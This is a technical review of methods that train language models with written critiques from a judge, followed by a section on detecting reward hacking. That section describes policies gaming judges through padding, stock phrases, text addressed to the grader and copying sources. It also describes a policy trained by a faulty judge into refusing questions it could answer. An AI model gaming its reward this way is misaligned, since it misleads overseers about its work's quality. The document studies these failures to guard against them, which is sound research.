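| Method | Knights and Knaves | Binary Matrix | Shortest Path | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 5.8 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 37.6 / 37.6 | 2.5 / 2.5 |
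| GRPO on single attempts | 37.3 | 12.5 | 38.5 | 52.6 / 55.8 | 5.8 / 4.2 |
| GRPO on both attempts | 35.2 | 95.0 | 38.4 | 52.3 / 57.8 | 2.5 / 5.0 |
| Feedback Descent | 5.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 41.5 / 42.4 | 4.5 / 5.4 |
| RLTF-SD | 80.2 | 97.6 | 83.0 | 54.8 / 59.8 | 8.8 / 5.8 |
| RLTF-FM | 88.0 | 97.8 | 90.5 | 56.7 / 63.6 | 8.3 / 5.8 |

The Shortest Path task shows how a critique can help when scores don't. The policy has to find a route through a grid or answer that none exists. Under ordinary GRPO, it got stuck answering "infeasible" regardless of the grid. In one example, a critique pointed out a legal move the policy had missed, and the policy's second attempt reached the destination.

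The gains in mathematics were much smaller, and the policy still depended on critiques. After training on DAPO with RLTF-FM, it solved 25.0% of the AIME problems with a critique but only 8.3% without one. Song and colleagues suggest that RLTF-SD works better for writing because revised stories are closer to what the policy would write anyway. They say RLTF-FM works better for mathematics because the feedback there is more subjective and so easier to predict, which seems backwards.

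### What the writing scores leave open

Only models scored the writing. GPT-4.1-mini judged WritingBench. Song and colleagues don't name the LitBench judge, which may be the same model that provided the training rewards. They also trained without a penalty for drift. Such a penalty would have limited how far the policy could move towards whatever a judge overrates. So the scores don't show that readers would prefer the stories.

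It's also unclear how much of the improvement on stories came from the content of the critiques, since some of it may have come simply from having a second attempt to learn from. On Knights and Knaves and mathematics, the researchers replaced each critique with a one-sentence verdict of correct or incorrect, and found that full critiques worked better with RLTF-SD. They didn't run a similar test on stories, which would give the policy only its score before it revised.

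The judge was also about 29 times the size of the policy, so it may have passed on some of its own ability. In one mathematics example, the policy added 54,872 and 1,969 incorrectly. The critique gave the correct total, 56,841, and the policy used it in its revision. A critique of a story could likewise supply a better plot. GRPO on single drafts had no such help, so its lower score doesn't show that critiques are better than scores from an equally capable source. A fairer test would use a judge of the policy's own size or fine-tune the policy on stories written by the large judge.

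### Critique-GRPO

An earlier method offers some evidence on the size of the judge, though only for questions with checkable answers. In *Critique-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put revisions into the same group as the original answers. They began with a 7-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving under GRPO and still failed all four attempts on 29% of its training questions. When they told it only that its answers were wrong, it corrected at least one answer for 7% of these questions. With step-by-step critiques, it did so for 55%, even though only 60% of the critiques were valid.

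The method has three steps:

1. The policy answers a question several times. If every answer is wrong, it revises each one after reading a critique.
2. The program adds a few revisions to the group, choosing correct ones first.
3. The program subtracts the mean reward of the whole group, including the revisions, and trains the policy on all the answers as replies to the original question.

A correct revision gives GRPO something to reward in a group that would otherwise produce no update. The program also gives extra weight to revision tokens that the policy is currently unlikely to write, and it removes the penalty for drift.

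| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Average accuracy on eight tests |
|---|---|
| GRPO without the penalty for drift | 42.7% |
| Critique-GRPO, told only that the answer is wrong | 44.6% |
| Critique-GRPO, told the correct answer as well | 45.3% |
| Critique-GRPO, step-by-step critique | 47.1% |

Telling the policy only that its answer was wrong produced nearly half the gain, so having it try again helped even without an explanation. In a separate breakdown, adding revisions based on critiques raised accuracy by 0.6 points, choosing better revisions by 0.7, and giving extra weight to unlikely tokens by 3.1. That last gain still depends on the critiques, since the extra weight applies only to revisions.

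A small judge worked at least as well as larger ones here. Critiques from a specialised model with 7 billion parameters led to an average score of 48.0%, compared with 47.1% for GPT-4o and 46.8% for a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. When Qwen3-8B critiqued its own answers, it reached 68.1%, almost the same as the 68.3% in the main experiment with that model. This weakens the objection that critiques help only by passing on a larger model's ability, but Zhang and colleagues tested mathematics, science and general reasoning, not open-ended writing. A model may be better at finding errors in its own algebra than at noticing that a story it wrote is dull.

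Another baseline ran GRPO first and then fine-tuned the policy on corrected versions of its remaining failures. It reached 43.2%, nearly four points below Critique-GRPO, so using revisions throughout training worked better than fine-tuning on them at the end.

### Critiques of a whole group

Critique-GRPO revises each answer separately, although other answers to the same prompt may contain useful ideas. For example, one library summary may include the roof repair but omit the closing date, while another does the opposite. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces GOLF, short for group-level language feedback, which shows the policy all the failed attempts at once, together with their critiques.

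The policy then writes a new group of answers. If none of the original answers succeeded, the program replaces one of them with a randomly chosen successful new answer. In a group of eight with pass-or-fail rewards, the mean becomes 1/8, so the new answer gets an advantage of +0.875 and the seven failures get −0.125 each. The policy also trains on combining and revising answers, and for this the program compares the new answers only with each other.

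Huang and colleagues keep a version of the importance weights that Song and colleagues dropped. For each token of the new answer, $u$ is its probability without the feedback divided by its earlier probability with the feedback. The program replaces this ratio with

$$f(u) = \frac{u}{u + 0.1}$$

A token with a ratio of 0.1 then affects the update about three times as much as one with a ratio of 1. With ordinary weights, it would affect the update a tenth as much. The policy can therefore learn unfamiliar phrases without the enormous products that made weights for whole texts unusable.

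GOLF was tested on open-ended writing, with Critique-GRPO as one of the comparisons.

Huang and colleagues trained on 7,500 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. Qwen3-235B provided the training rewards and critiques, and GPT-4o scored the results. These are the scores out of 100 on the CreativeWriting-v3 test.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.96 | 63.27 |
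| GRPO, rating from 1 to 10 | 64.10 | 69.56 |
| GRPO, comparison with a GPT-4o answer | 62.95 | 68.08 |
| GRPO, rating with a rubric | 68.12 | 69.21 |
| Critique-GRPO | 65.76 | 67.30 |
| GOLF | 66.21 | 70.78 |

GOLF and Critique-GRPO both took their rewards from comparisons with a GPT-4o answer, so the third row is the fairest comparison for them. GOLF scored about three points higher than that row with both models. Critique-GRPO scored 2.8 points higher with Llama but 0.8 lower with Qwen. A rubric did as well as GOLF on average, scoring higher with Llama and lower with Qwen, and it needs no revisions. So for creative writing, this experiment gives no clear reason to prefer adding critiques to the loop over using a better score.

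Huang and colleagues report a larger advantage across their five open-ended benchmarks. With Llama, GOLF averaged 50.2 and the next best method 40.9, but one of the scores in that average looks doubtful. The table lists GOLF at 69.67 on a length-corrected version of AlpacaEval, 61% above GRPO with the same kind of reward, while the text reports a 12.7% improvement on AlpacaEval. With Qwen, GOLF led the next best method by 2.2 points.

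Both kinds of feedback seemed to help. Removing the critiques lowered the average score on open-ended tasks by 18.9%, and showing the policy only one attempt lowered it by 12.2%. GOLF matched the final results of ordinary GRPO in less than half the training steps, but each step includes generating a second group of answers, so the reduction in computation is smaller.

### Rewards for spans of text

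A critique can also be turned into several numbers, each attached to a different part of a draft. Huang and colleagues describe two earlier lines of work, from 2024 and 2025, that train reward models to turn comments into rewards for single tokens or for *spans* (stretches of text such as a phrase or sentence). Text2Grad is one of these methods. Unlike GRPO's usual advantage, a span reward can penalise the sentence about angry residents without penalising the accurate opening.

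Song and colleagues object that this turns the critique back into numbers and so discards most of its meaning. The numbers still record where a fault is, which can be very useful, as the hidden-solution example by Xu and colleagues showed. But they omit the proposed fix, so the policy has to find a better sentence by trial and error.

Neither Song and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues included span rewards in their writing experiments, so their results don't show how span rewards would compare on stories. Omissions would be a particular problem. The library summary leaves out the roof repair and the closing date, so no span in the draft contains either of them.

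## Training towards a copy of the model that has read the critique

Self-distillation can deal with an omission such as the roof repair, because it trains the policy at the places where the repair could have come up. For the library article, one step works like this:

1. The policy summarises the article.
2. The judge comments on the summary and points out that the roof repair is missing.
3. A copy of the policy, the teacher, receives the article and the comment. It doesn't write a summary of its own. The program feeds it the policy's summary and records, at each position, the probabilities it gives to the possible next tokens.
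4. The program compares these probabilities with the policy's and adjusts the policy's weights to bring the two closer together.

After training, the policy works without the judge or the teacher.

Suppose the summary has reached "because too few people use it". The policy gives a full stop a probability of 0.6 and the word "and" 0.4. The teacher has read that a second reason is missing, so it gives the full stop 0.2 and "and" 0.8. The reverse KL divergence at this position is

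$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.2} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.8} \approx 0.66 - 0.28 = 0.38 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit for divergence computed with natural logarithms. If an update changes the policy's probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6, the divergence falls to 0.10 nats.

The same probabilities give each token its own advantage, the log of the teacher's probability minus the log of the policy's. The full stop gets −1.10, and "and" would have got +0.69. Words that the comment doesn't affect get values near zero, because both copies give them nearly the same probability.

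The method needs no score or second draft, unlike the self-distillation method of Song and colleagues. But the teacher only assesses text that the policy wrote. If the policy wrote a full stop where the teacher gives "and" a higher probability, the update makes "and" more likely but doesn't train the policy on the words that would follow. The teacher can guide those words only after the policy writes "and" in a later rollout.

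Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) call their version of this Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. They designed it for tasks with written feedback, such as error messages from a program. When the only feedback was pass or fail, they gave the teacher a successful rollout to read instead. SDPO reached higher accuracy than strong reinforcement learning methods, with fewer samples, on scientific reasoning, tool use and competitive programming. *MulFeRL* (2026), which used SDPO with GPT-4o critiques as a baseline, notes that SDPO requires no separate reward model.

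### Experiential Learning

In July 2026, Ye and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Tsinghua University applied the idea to open-ended requests with a method called Experiential Learning. The judge, which they call a coach, first checks the response against a rubric and rates it from 1 to 10. It then turns its analysis into general advice for similar tasks, leaving out details of this response. The teacher receives the prompt with only this advice placed before it. Unlike the coach in *Learning to Coach*, this one is not trained.

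In one of the paper's examples, the policy wrote a travel guide chapter that described Morocco, its food and its culture as "amazing". The coach advised it to vary the descriptions and support general claims with details a reader can picture. For the library summary, a coach might write "Give every reason the source gives for a decision, and report only reactions it mentions." Other advice in the paper is much vaguer. After one factual question, the coach recommended accuracy, clarity and directness, which would suit nearly any question.

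With $e$ for the advice, $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the policy's response, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid e, x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the response up to position $t$. This is the average over all positions of the divergence in the example with the full stop. In practice, the program computes it over the 256 tokens that the policy considers most likely at each position. The teacher is the policy as it was before training, and it stays frozen.

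Ye and colleagues trained two policies, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B, on 7,500 requests that people had made to chatbots. GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each request. They tried two coaches for each policy, GPT-4o and a frozen copy of the policy's starting version. For comparison, they also trained the policies with GRPO on 1–10 ratings that the same coach model gave using the same rubrics. Both methods take about as long to run because most of the time goes to generating responses and feedback.

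The first test used 250 requests held out from the training collection, and the other four were public tests that the policies hadn't trained on. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard report the percentage of comparisons that a policy won against GPT-4 Turbo. WildBench also compares responses with GPT-4 Turbo's, but scores them from −100 to 100. The remaining two tests are scored out of 100.

| Policy and judge or coach | Training | Held-out requests | AlpacaEval | WildBench | ArenaHard | Creative Writing v3 |
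|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 78.1 | 34.5 | 17.6 | 29.1 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3-8B with its own copy | GRPO | 79.2 | 37.3 | 18.4 | 30.5 | 74.3 |
| | Experiential Learning | 80.0 | 40.0 | 21.8 | 31.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o | GRPO | 80.4 | 38.2 | 19.2 | 31.2 | 74.4 |
| | Experiential Learning | 80.7 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 31.9 | 75.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B | None | 75.7 | 43.6 | 39.0 | 21.8 | 78.7 |
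| OLMo-3-7B with its own copy | GRPO | 76.0 | 45.9 | 42.1 | 23.3 | 78.8 |
| | Experiential Learning | 77.1 | 50.8 | 47.5 | 26.2 | 78.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B with GPT-4o | GRPO | 76.8 | 44.7 | 40.3 | 22.5 | 77.8 |
| | Experiential Learning | 78.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 | 25.1 | 78.0 |

Experiential Learning scored higher than GRPO in 18 of the 20 comparisons. GRPO scored higher on AlpacaEval when GPT-4o advised Qwen, 38.2% to 37.4%, and the two methods tied on creative writing when OLMo judged itself. The largest gains came on WildBench and AlpacaEval, which cover general requests.

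The evidence is weaker for creative writing, where the method helped only one of the two policies, as assessed by GPT-4o. Qwen's score rose from 73.8 to 76.0 when a copy of itself was the judge, and to 74.3 under GRPO. With either method, OLMo gained 0.1 points when it judged itself and got slightly worse when GPT-4o was the judge.

A stronger coach wasn't clearly better. With OLMo, advice from a copy of the policy led to higher scores than advice from GPT-4o on four of the five tests. This partly answers the objection that critiques help only when they come from a much larger model, though GPT-4o still wrote the rubrics that the coaches used in every run.

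GPT-4o also graded all five tests, so in half of the runs the same model wrote the rubrics, supplied the feedback and marked the results. Ye and colleagues say that a stronger evaluator confirmed the main trends, but they give no figures for this and report no human ratings. The figures for trained policies are also averages over the three best of about eight checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved every 10 steps during a run of about 88 steps. Selecting the best checkpoints makes both methods look better relative to the untrained model, which had only one version to test. It doesn't necessarily favour one method over the other, but some of the gaps between them are only a few tenths of a point.

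### What the teacher should read

Ye and colleagues tested how much extracting advice matters, using Qwen3-1.7B as the policy and Qwen3-4B as the coach. They also measured accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length.

| What the policy learned from | Held-out requests | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 64.8 | 68.0 |
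| GRPO on a 1–10 rating | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Teacher with the full critique | 67.9 | 64.6 |
| Teacher with the rubric alone | 68.1 | 65.6 |
| Teacher with one of nine fixed pieces of advice | 66.3 | 68.5 |
| Teacher with the extracted advice | 68.6 | 68.8 |

The full critique and the rubric alone both beat GRPO only narrowly, and both made the policy worse at following instructions. The rubric contains nothing about the policy's response, yet it accounts for 3.3 of the 3.8 points that the full method gained over the untrained model. In this test, then, most of the improvement may have come from telling the teacher what a good answer needs, and only a little from commenting on what the policy wrote.

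Ye and colleagues suggest that critiques and rubrics push the teacher towards the language of evaluation, which the policy then imitates. Another possible cause is that the prompt presents the critique as feedback on an earlier attempt and asks the teacher for a better one, but the program then has the teacher assess the earlier attempt word by word, as if it were the improved answer. Adding the earlier attempt to the prompt made matters worse, and training broke down within a few steps.

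In the fifth row, the coach could only pick from a list of instructions, such as to be more concise, to be more creative, or to make no significant change. An instruction from this list conveys no more information than a 1–10 rating, and using it did 1.4 points worse.

The experiment lacks a control for advice that could apply to any response. Kim and colleagues included one by giving their actor critiques of other drafts. The equivalent here would be to give the teacher advice that the coach extracted from a response to a different request. If the score stayed close to 68.6, the coach's reading of the particular response would hardly matter.

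Two papers from June 2026 give the teacher a rubric instead of a critique. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) first tested Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions, where it met 33% of the weighted criteria without the rubric in its prompt and 78% with it. They then trained the model, without the rubric, to match a frozen copy that had the rubric in its prompt. Their loss was a compromise between the forward and reverse KL divergences, with a limit on its size.

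Training towards a copy of the model that has read the critique produced nearly the same gains as GRPO with GPT-4o-mini judging 16 rollouts per prompt. These gains are averages over four Qwen models and two tests in each field.

| Field | Gain from GRPO | Gain from rubric-guided self-distillation | Judge calls under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5.9 points | 6.1 points | about 1.0 million |
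| Science | 4.5 points | 4.9 points | about 1.6 million |

The new method makes no judge calls during training. Rezaei and colleagues call its quality equal to GRPO's, because most of their results come from single runs and repeated runs in one setting differed by about 0.4 points. GRPO did better in some settings when they gave it a stronger judge.

Much of what the rubric adds doesn't carry over to new questions. After training, Qwen2.5-7B improved by 11.9 points on the held-out medical questions, far less than the 45 points it gained when given the rubric. A rubric for one medical question lists the facts its answer needs, which may be useless for the next question. The same would be true of a rubric that lists the roof repair.

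Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reward Supervision*, create their rubrics by giving a model the question and an ideal reference answer and asking it for 5 to 15 weighted criteria. A teacher that reads such a rubric therefore gets much of the reference answer in another form. This works for questions that have an expert answer, but a story prompt has no ideal answer from which to derive the criteria.

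### Updating the teacher, and what the policy forgets

A frozen teacher limits how much the policy can improve, since it is the untrained model with some extra text. Ye and colleagues therefore tried replacing the teacher with the latest policy after each pass through the data. These are the results for Qwen3-8B with a copy of itself as the coach.

| Training | Held-out requests | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
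| None | 78.1 | 83.5 |
| GRPO | 79.2 | 81.3 |
| Frozen teacher | 80.0 | 83.1 |
| Updated teacher | 80.7 | 74.9 |
| Updated teacher, with general prompts added | 80.7 | 79.9 |

Updating the teacher raised the main score by 0.7 points but lowered IFEval accuracy from 83.1% to 74.9%. The frozen teacher probably preserves old skills because its targets still reflect the original model's behavior. Updating the teacher removes from the next target anything the policy has lost.

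Adding one general prompt for every four training requests recovered 5.0 of the 8.2 lost points. The original model acted as the teacher on these prompts and received no advice, so training pulled the policy back towards its earlier behaviour. The policy still followed instructions less reliably than the one with the frozen teacher, so the extra 0.7 points came with a considerable drawback.

Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, address a different weakness, which is that SDPO doesn't train the teacher to use feedback well. They found that the teacher got worse at telling correct responses from incorrect ones during training. Their method, Variational Policy Distillation (VPD), alternates between training the teacher and training the policy. The teacher and policy share one set of weights and differ only in whether the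 prompt includes the feedback $c$.

For the teacher's turn, the program calculates for each response

$$\tilde r = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x, c)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

which is positive when reading the feedback makes the response more likely. Training raises $\tilde r$ for correct responses and lowers it for incorrect ones. The policy then takes five steps towards the improved teacher, using the same loss as SDPO, before the teacher's next turn. Updating the teacher after every step, or only after ten, worked less well.

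In this comparison, the feedback was error messages and failed tests for programming, and a correct response from the same group for science. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Task and policy | No training | GRPO | SDPO | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, Qwen3-8B | 28.1 | 45.6 | 47.3 | 49.6 |
| Science, Qwen3-8B | 47.9 | 73.1 | 74.4 | 77.2 |
| Science, Qwen3-1.7B | 43.6 | 69.8 | 66.3 | 74.3 |
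| Science, OLMo-3-7B | 27.7 | 65.7 | 66.1 | 70.8 |

VPD also worked when the model critiqued its own failures, reaching 78.1% in science with Qwen3-8B, compared with 74.9% for SDPO. VPD took 30% to 55% longer to run than SDPO. To use it for stories, developers would need to sort stories into successes and failures to train the teacher, which would mean relying on the judge's verdict again.

The same study found that self-distillation does serious harm in two situations. When the researchers applied SDPO to base models, which haven't yet learned to follow instructions, performance fell to nearly zero. SDPO also collapsed on difficult mathematics. VPD delayed the decline in both cases but finished below GRPO, which reached 83.8% on MATH500 with Qwen3-8B. Li and colleagues suspect that base models can't make sense of the feedback. They think that in mathematics, following the teacher at every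 token discourages exploration and can reinforce a mistaken step.

*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues, 2026) describes three more reports of problems. Kaur and colleagues found that self-distillation worsened the performance of models that reason at length. Harne and colleagues found that the extra information biases the teacher. Pan and colleagues found that the teacher's probabilities differ from the policy's mainly on words that affect style, not on the words needed to solve the problem. This wastes most of the signal in a mathematics solution, though in a story some of the style words would be worth changing.

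Rezaei and colleagues found a related problem in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The teacher's reasoning may refer to the rubric, which the policy never sees. Computing the loss only on the final answer raised scores by 2 to 4 points.

### Whether the teacher reacts to the error

This training assumes that the teacher's probabilities change where the policy went wrong. Maniparambil and colleagues tested this on wrong solutions to logic puzzles and mathematics problems. Other models had marked the sentences with errors. The teacher was the same model as the policy, but with either a correct reference solution or a critique in its prompt.

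Any long text in the prompt can shift a model's probabilities somewhat, so the researchers used a placebo. They ran each solution through the teacher twice, once with the right critique and once with a critique of a solution to another problem, and subtracted the second result from the first. When the teacher was given a reference solution instead of a critique, the placebo was the reference solution to another problem. They then checked whether the remaining shift was larger just after an error than after sound sentences in the same solution, and whether it made the policy's words after the error less likely.

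The table gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B in standard deviations of the shifts after sound sentences. If a teacher corrects errors, its reaction should be positive and the change in probability should be negative.

| What the teacher read | Puzzles: reaction | Puzzles: change in probability | Mathematics: reaction | Mathematics: change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | −0.17 | +0.11 | +0.14 | −0.14 |
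| Critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.75 | −0.62 | +0.99 | −0.90 |
| Critique by Qwen3-1.7B itself | +0.16 | −0.07 | +0.25 | −0.14 |

When the teacher was given the reference solution, its probabilities hardly shifted at the errors, and the average shift over a whole solution didn't reliably separate right solutions from wrong ones. When it was given GPT-5.2's critique, they shifted clearly, although GPT-5.2 had worked from the same reference solution. Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that finding an error takes a search, which a model can carry out while writing a critique but not while only assigning probabilities to text it didn't write.

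Each critique quoted the faulty sentence and gave a reason. The quotation mainly affected where the teacher's predictions changed, and the reason affected what they changed to. On the puzzles, the probability of the policy's words dropped by 0.62 when the critique included the reason, but by only 0.16 when the researchers removed it. With a larger teacher, the quotation alone made the mistake more likely. A critique that quotes "Many residents are angry about the decision" should therefore also explain that the article doesn't mention anger.

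The corrections were often words such as "Wait" and "But". These were the teacher's first choice for 23.9% of the tokens examined after an error in a puzzle, compared with 7.7% elsewhere. Such corrections are useful in a long chain of reasoning, where the model can go back and repair a mistake. But a summary that continued "Wait, the article doesn't mention any anger" would be worse than one that left the mistake alone. In prose, the policy has to avoid writing the error at all, so a signal that arrives after the faulty sentence may be much less useful.

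In a small experiment, Maniparambil and colleagues trained the policy on 320 puzzles with 4 to 8 characters and tested it on puzzles with 9 to 11. They applied the critique's signal only to the quoted sentence and the 50 tokens after it.

| Training of OLMo-3-7B | Larger puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.9% |
| GRPO and self-distillation from solutions | 56.7% |
| The same, with critiques by the policy itself | 59.3% |
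| The same, with critiques by GPT-5 mini | 60.6% |

The policy's own critiques provided two thirds of the extra gain and took up only 6% of the training time. But both critics could read the correct solution, so the result doesn't show that a model can correct itself unaided.

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found a similar weakness in a separate, larger teacher. Qwen3-4B continued mathematics solutions that a smaller model had begun badly. On problems it could usually solve, its accuracy fell from 82% when it started from scratch to 29% when it continued from near the end of a faulty solution. From that point, 35% of its continuations reached the smaller model's wrong answer. Yet when it was asked to point out errors, 73% to 81% of those it identified were real, regardless of how accurate its continuations were.

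The method based on this finding, CriticOPD, has the smaller model keep its text up to the last error and rewrite the rest after reading the teacher's critique. The teacher then assesses the new text with the critique in its prompt, while the smaller model trains without the critique. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 54.7%, compared with 50.1% for ordinary distillation. Reading the critique also increased the teacher's preference for 64-token continuations that corrected the error over those that continued it, from 0.24 to 1.47 nats per token.

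The content of the critique explains only part of the gain. Replacing the critique with generic feedback lowered accuracy by 1.5 points but preserved about two thirds of the improvement. Giving the smaller model only the correct answer lowered accuracy by 5.9 points, probably because it learned to state answers without deriving them.

Both papers used tasks with known solutions, so their results help explain how critiques can improve reasoning but provide little evidence about prose. The experiment by Ye and colleagues, in which full critiques did worse than general advice, doesn't necessarily contradict these results, because it spread the signal over the whole response and gave the teacher a critique organised by rubric criteria. None of these studies tested critiques that quote a fault in a story or summary, explain it and affect only the words around it.

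### Textual feedback in a released model

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used this last approach in a commercial product. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the company trained its coding model on long sessions in which the model writes messages, edits files and uses tools. A session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so one reward at the end does little to identify a single mistake in the middle.

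When a message could have been better, Cursor writes a short hint and inserts it just before that message. The model with the hint is the teacher, and the model without it is the student. Cursor adds a KL loss that trains the student towards the teacher on that message only, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues on the whole session. For example, if the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, the hint lists the available tools. The teacher then gives the wrong tool a lower probability and a valid one a higher one.

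Because the hint about the likely mistake comes before the message, the teacher can avoid the mistake from the first word instead of breaking off with "Wait" to correct it too late. Cursor applied the method to tool errors, coding style and the way the model communicates with users. It mentions confusing explanations as one fault that such feedback can target, which is the closest its account comes to the problem of judging prose.

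Cursor gives no figures for the effect of the hints. TechTalks' *How Cursor’s Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs* (May 2026) credits self-distillation in its title, but Cursor made several other changes at the same time, including using 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous version and making the training environments more complex. Cursor's account is good evidence that the company found textual feedback practical enough to use in a released model, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the hints.

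## Detecting and limiting reward hacking during training

All four ways of using critiques depend on a judge, and judges make mistakes. A mistake that matters little on one summary can lastingly change how the trained model writes when it is repeated over thousands of rollouts. The reward then keeps rising after quality has stopped improving, which researchers call *over-optimisation*.

### How a small bias becomes a habit

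*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the judge's score for an output $y$ into three parts:

$$J(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the text's real quality, $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The policy is hacking its reward when the average of $B$ grows during training.

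Suppose eight summaries of the library article all deserve a 7, but two of them include a needless sentence about the history of libraries, and the judge gives those two an 8. The padded summaries then get an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. Because the summaries are equally good, the update comes entirely from the judge's bias. Once all eight are padded, the bias cancels out, but only the penalty for drift pushes the policy to drop the extra sentence. A summary with two needless sentences may then start the process again.

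Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, measured how a judge's errors spread to new prompts. They used GRPO to train two small models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. One strict judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After 120 steps, Llama refused to answer 98% of the other questions about former states' capitals that it had previously got right. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it answered 94% of the questions it had refused correctly, so it had not forgotten the capitals.

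To show that the twelve verdicts were responsible, Yue and Vance copied another judge's rejections and changed only those twelve by hand. Llama refused 31% of questions about the capitals of former states when none of the twelve were rejected, 85% when four were, and 97% when all twelve were. The policy also distinguished former states from present-day ones more sharply than its judges did. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states, but the policy it trained refused 89% of the questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states.

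Random errors didn't spread this way. The researchers built a grader that accepted wrong answers according to an arbitrary code computed from the question and answer. The policy learned to give wrong answers that this grader accepted on the training questions, but the grader accepted its wrong answers to new questions no more often than chance. A policy can only apply a judge's error to a new prompt if it can recognise the same pattern there, and length is one of the easiest to recognise. When a grader rewarded long answers, the policy's answers to new questions became longer in all eight runs.

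The percentages come from short factual answers, so they are weak evidence about prose. But a judge that slightly underrates sad endings could similarly teach a policy to stop writing them.

### Signs in stories and summaries

Developers can look for some kinds of hacking directly in the text. The examples in this table are invented.

| Sign | Example | What a program can count |
|---|---|---|
| Growing length | The library summary explains what a council does | Words per text |
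| Stock phrases | Story after story ends with "and for the first time, she understood" | Phrases that recur within or across texts |
| Ornate but empty prose | "The rain wept its silver grief upon the patient street" | Similes and adjectives per sentence, as a rough guide |
| Text addressed to the grader | "This summary faithfully covers every key point" | Words such as "summary" or "criteria" |
| Copying | The summary repeats the article's first sentence | Long runs of words that also occur in the source |
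| Invented detail | "Councillor Reed called the vote a disgrace" | Names, dates and numbers missing from the source |

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports two such signs in stories: repetition and stray symbols. Qwen3-4B's repetition score rose from 11.51 to 13.58 after ordinary training on rubric scores. It was 7.52 after training with the paper's own method, which uses comparisons between texts and a planned order of training material. Models that trained directly on their own verdicts inserted stray symbols. In one story, a string of underscores and punctuation marks interrupts a sentence. No reader would want stray symbols, so they are a clearer sign of hacking than a rise in length.

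Longer summaries may simply include more of the important facts. To check, developers can run the padding test in reverse by cutting the suspected padding from the policy's own texts. If the judge then lowers its scores even though people find nothing missing, the padding was increasing the reward.

### Copying from the source

A reward for faithfulness can encourage copying, because a sentence copied from the source is certain to agree with it. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) studies this in systems that search for relevant passages and then use them to answer a question. The reward is the share of the answer's sentences that a checker finds supported by the passages. Copied sentences always pass, but sentences in the model's own words might contain mistakes, so the policy can raise its reward by copying more, and a faithfulness judge would approve the resulting answers.

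The usual defences replaced one form of reward hacking with another. With a penalty for drift, the policy copied no more than it had originally, but it refused more than twice as many questions and gave shorter, emptier answers. With a penalty for copying, it refused most questions. The reward had never required the policy to say anything useful, so it could avoid risky sentences by copying, refusing or saying little.

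The paper's remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit, rewards a sentence only if the model didn't copy it, it adds something to the question, and the passages support it. According to an independent judge, this lowered the median error rate by 38%, and the policy wrote 46% more supported sentences of its own. Human annotators also found fewer errors.

The policy can take the same shortcut in summarisation. A news article often gives the main point in its first sentence, so a summary that copies this sentence can meet a judge's criteria for faithfulness, main point and concision. Developers could measure copying as the share of a summary's words that lie in runs of eight or more words from the article, excluding quotations. It's better to compare this share with that of the untrained policy or of good human summaries than to set a low limit, because names and figures have to match the source. Developers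 should also count the facts in each summary, in case the policy copies less by leaving out information.

### Why errors about the best outputs matter most

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes over-optimisation mainly to the judge's errors on the highest-scoring outputs, where it can't reliably distinguish excellent texts from great ones. As training makes high-scoring texts more common, these errors affect more of what the policy writes.

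A small calculation shows the effect. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the untrained policy and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drift, the best policy gives each text a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{J(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose 90% of the untrained policy's summaries are ordinary and deserve a 5, 9% are excellent and deserve a 9, and 1% are elaborately padded and deserve a 4. The judge scores the first two kinds correctly but gives the padded ones a 10. A smaller $\beta$ lets training push harder towards high scores.

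| | Ordinary | Excellent | Padded | Judge's average | True average |
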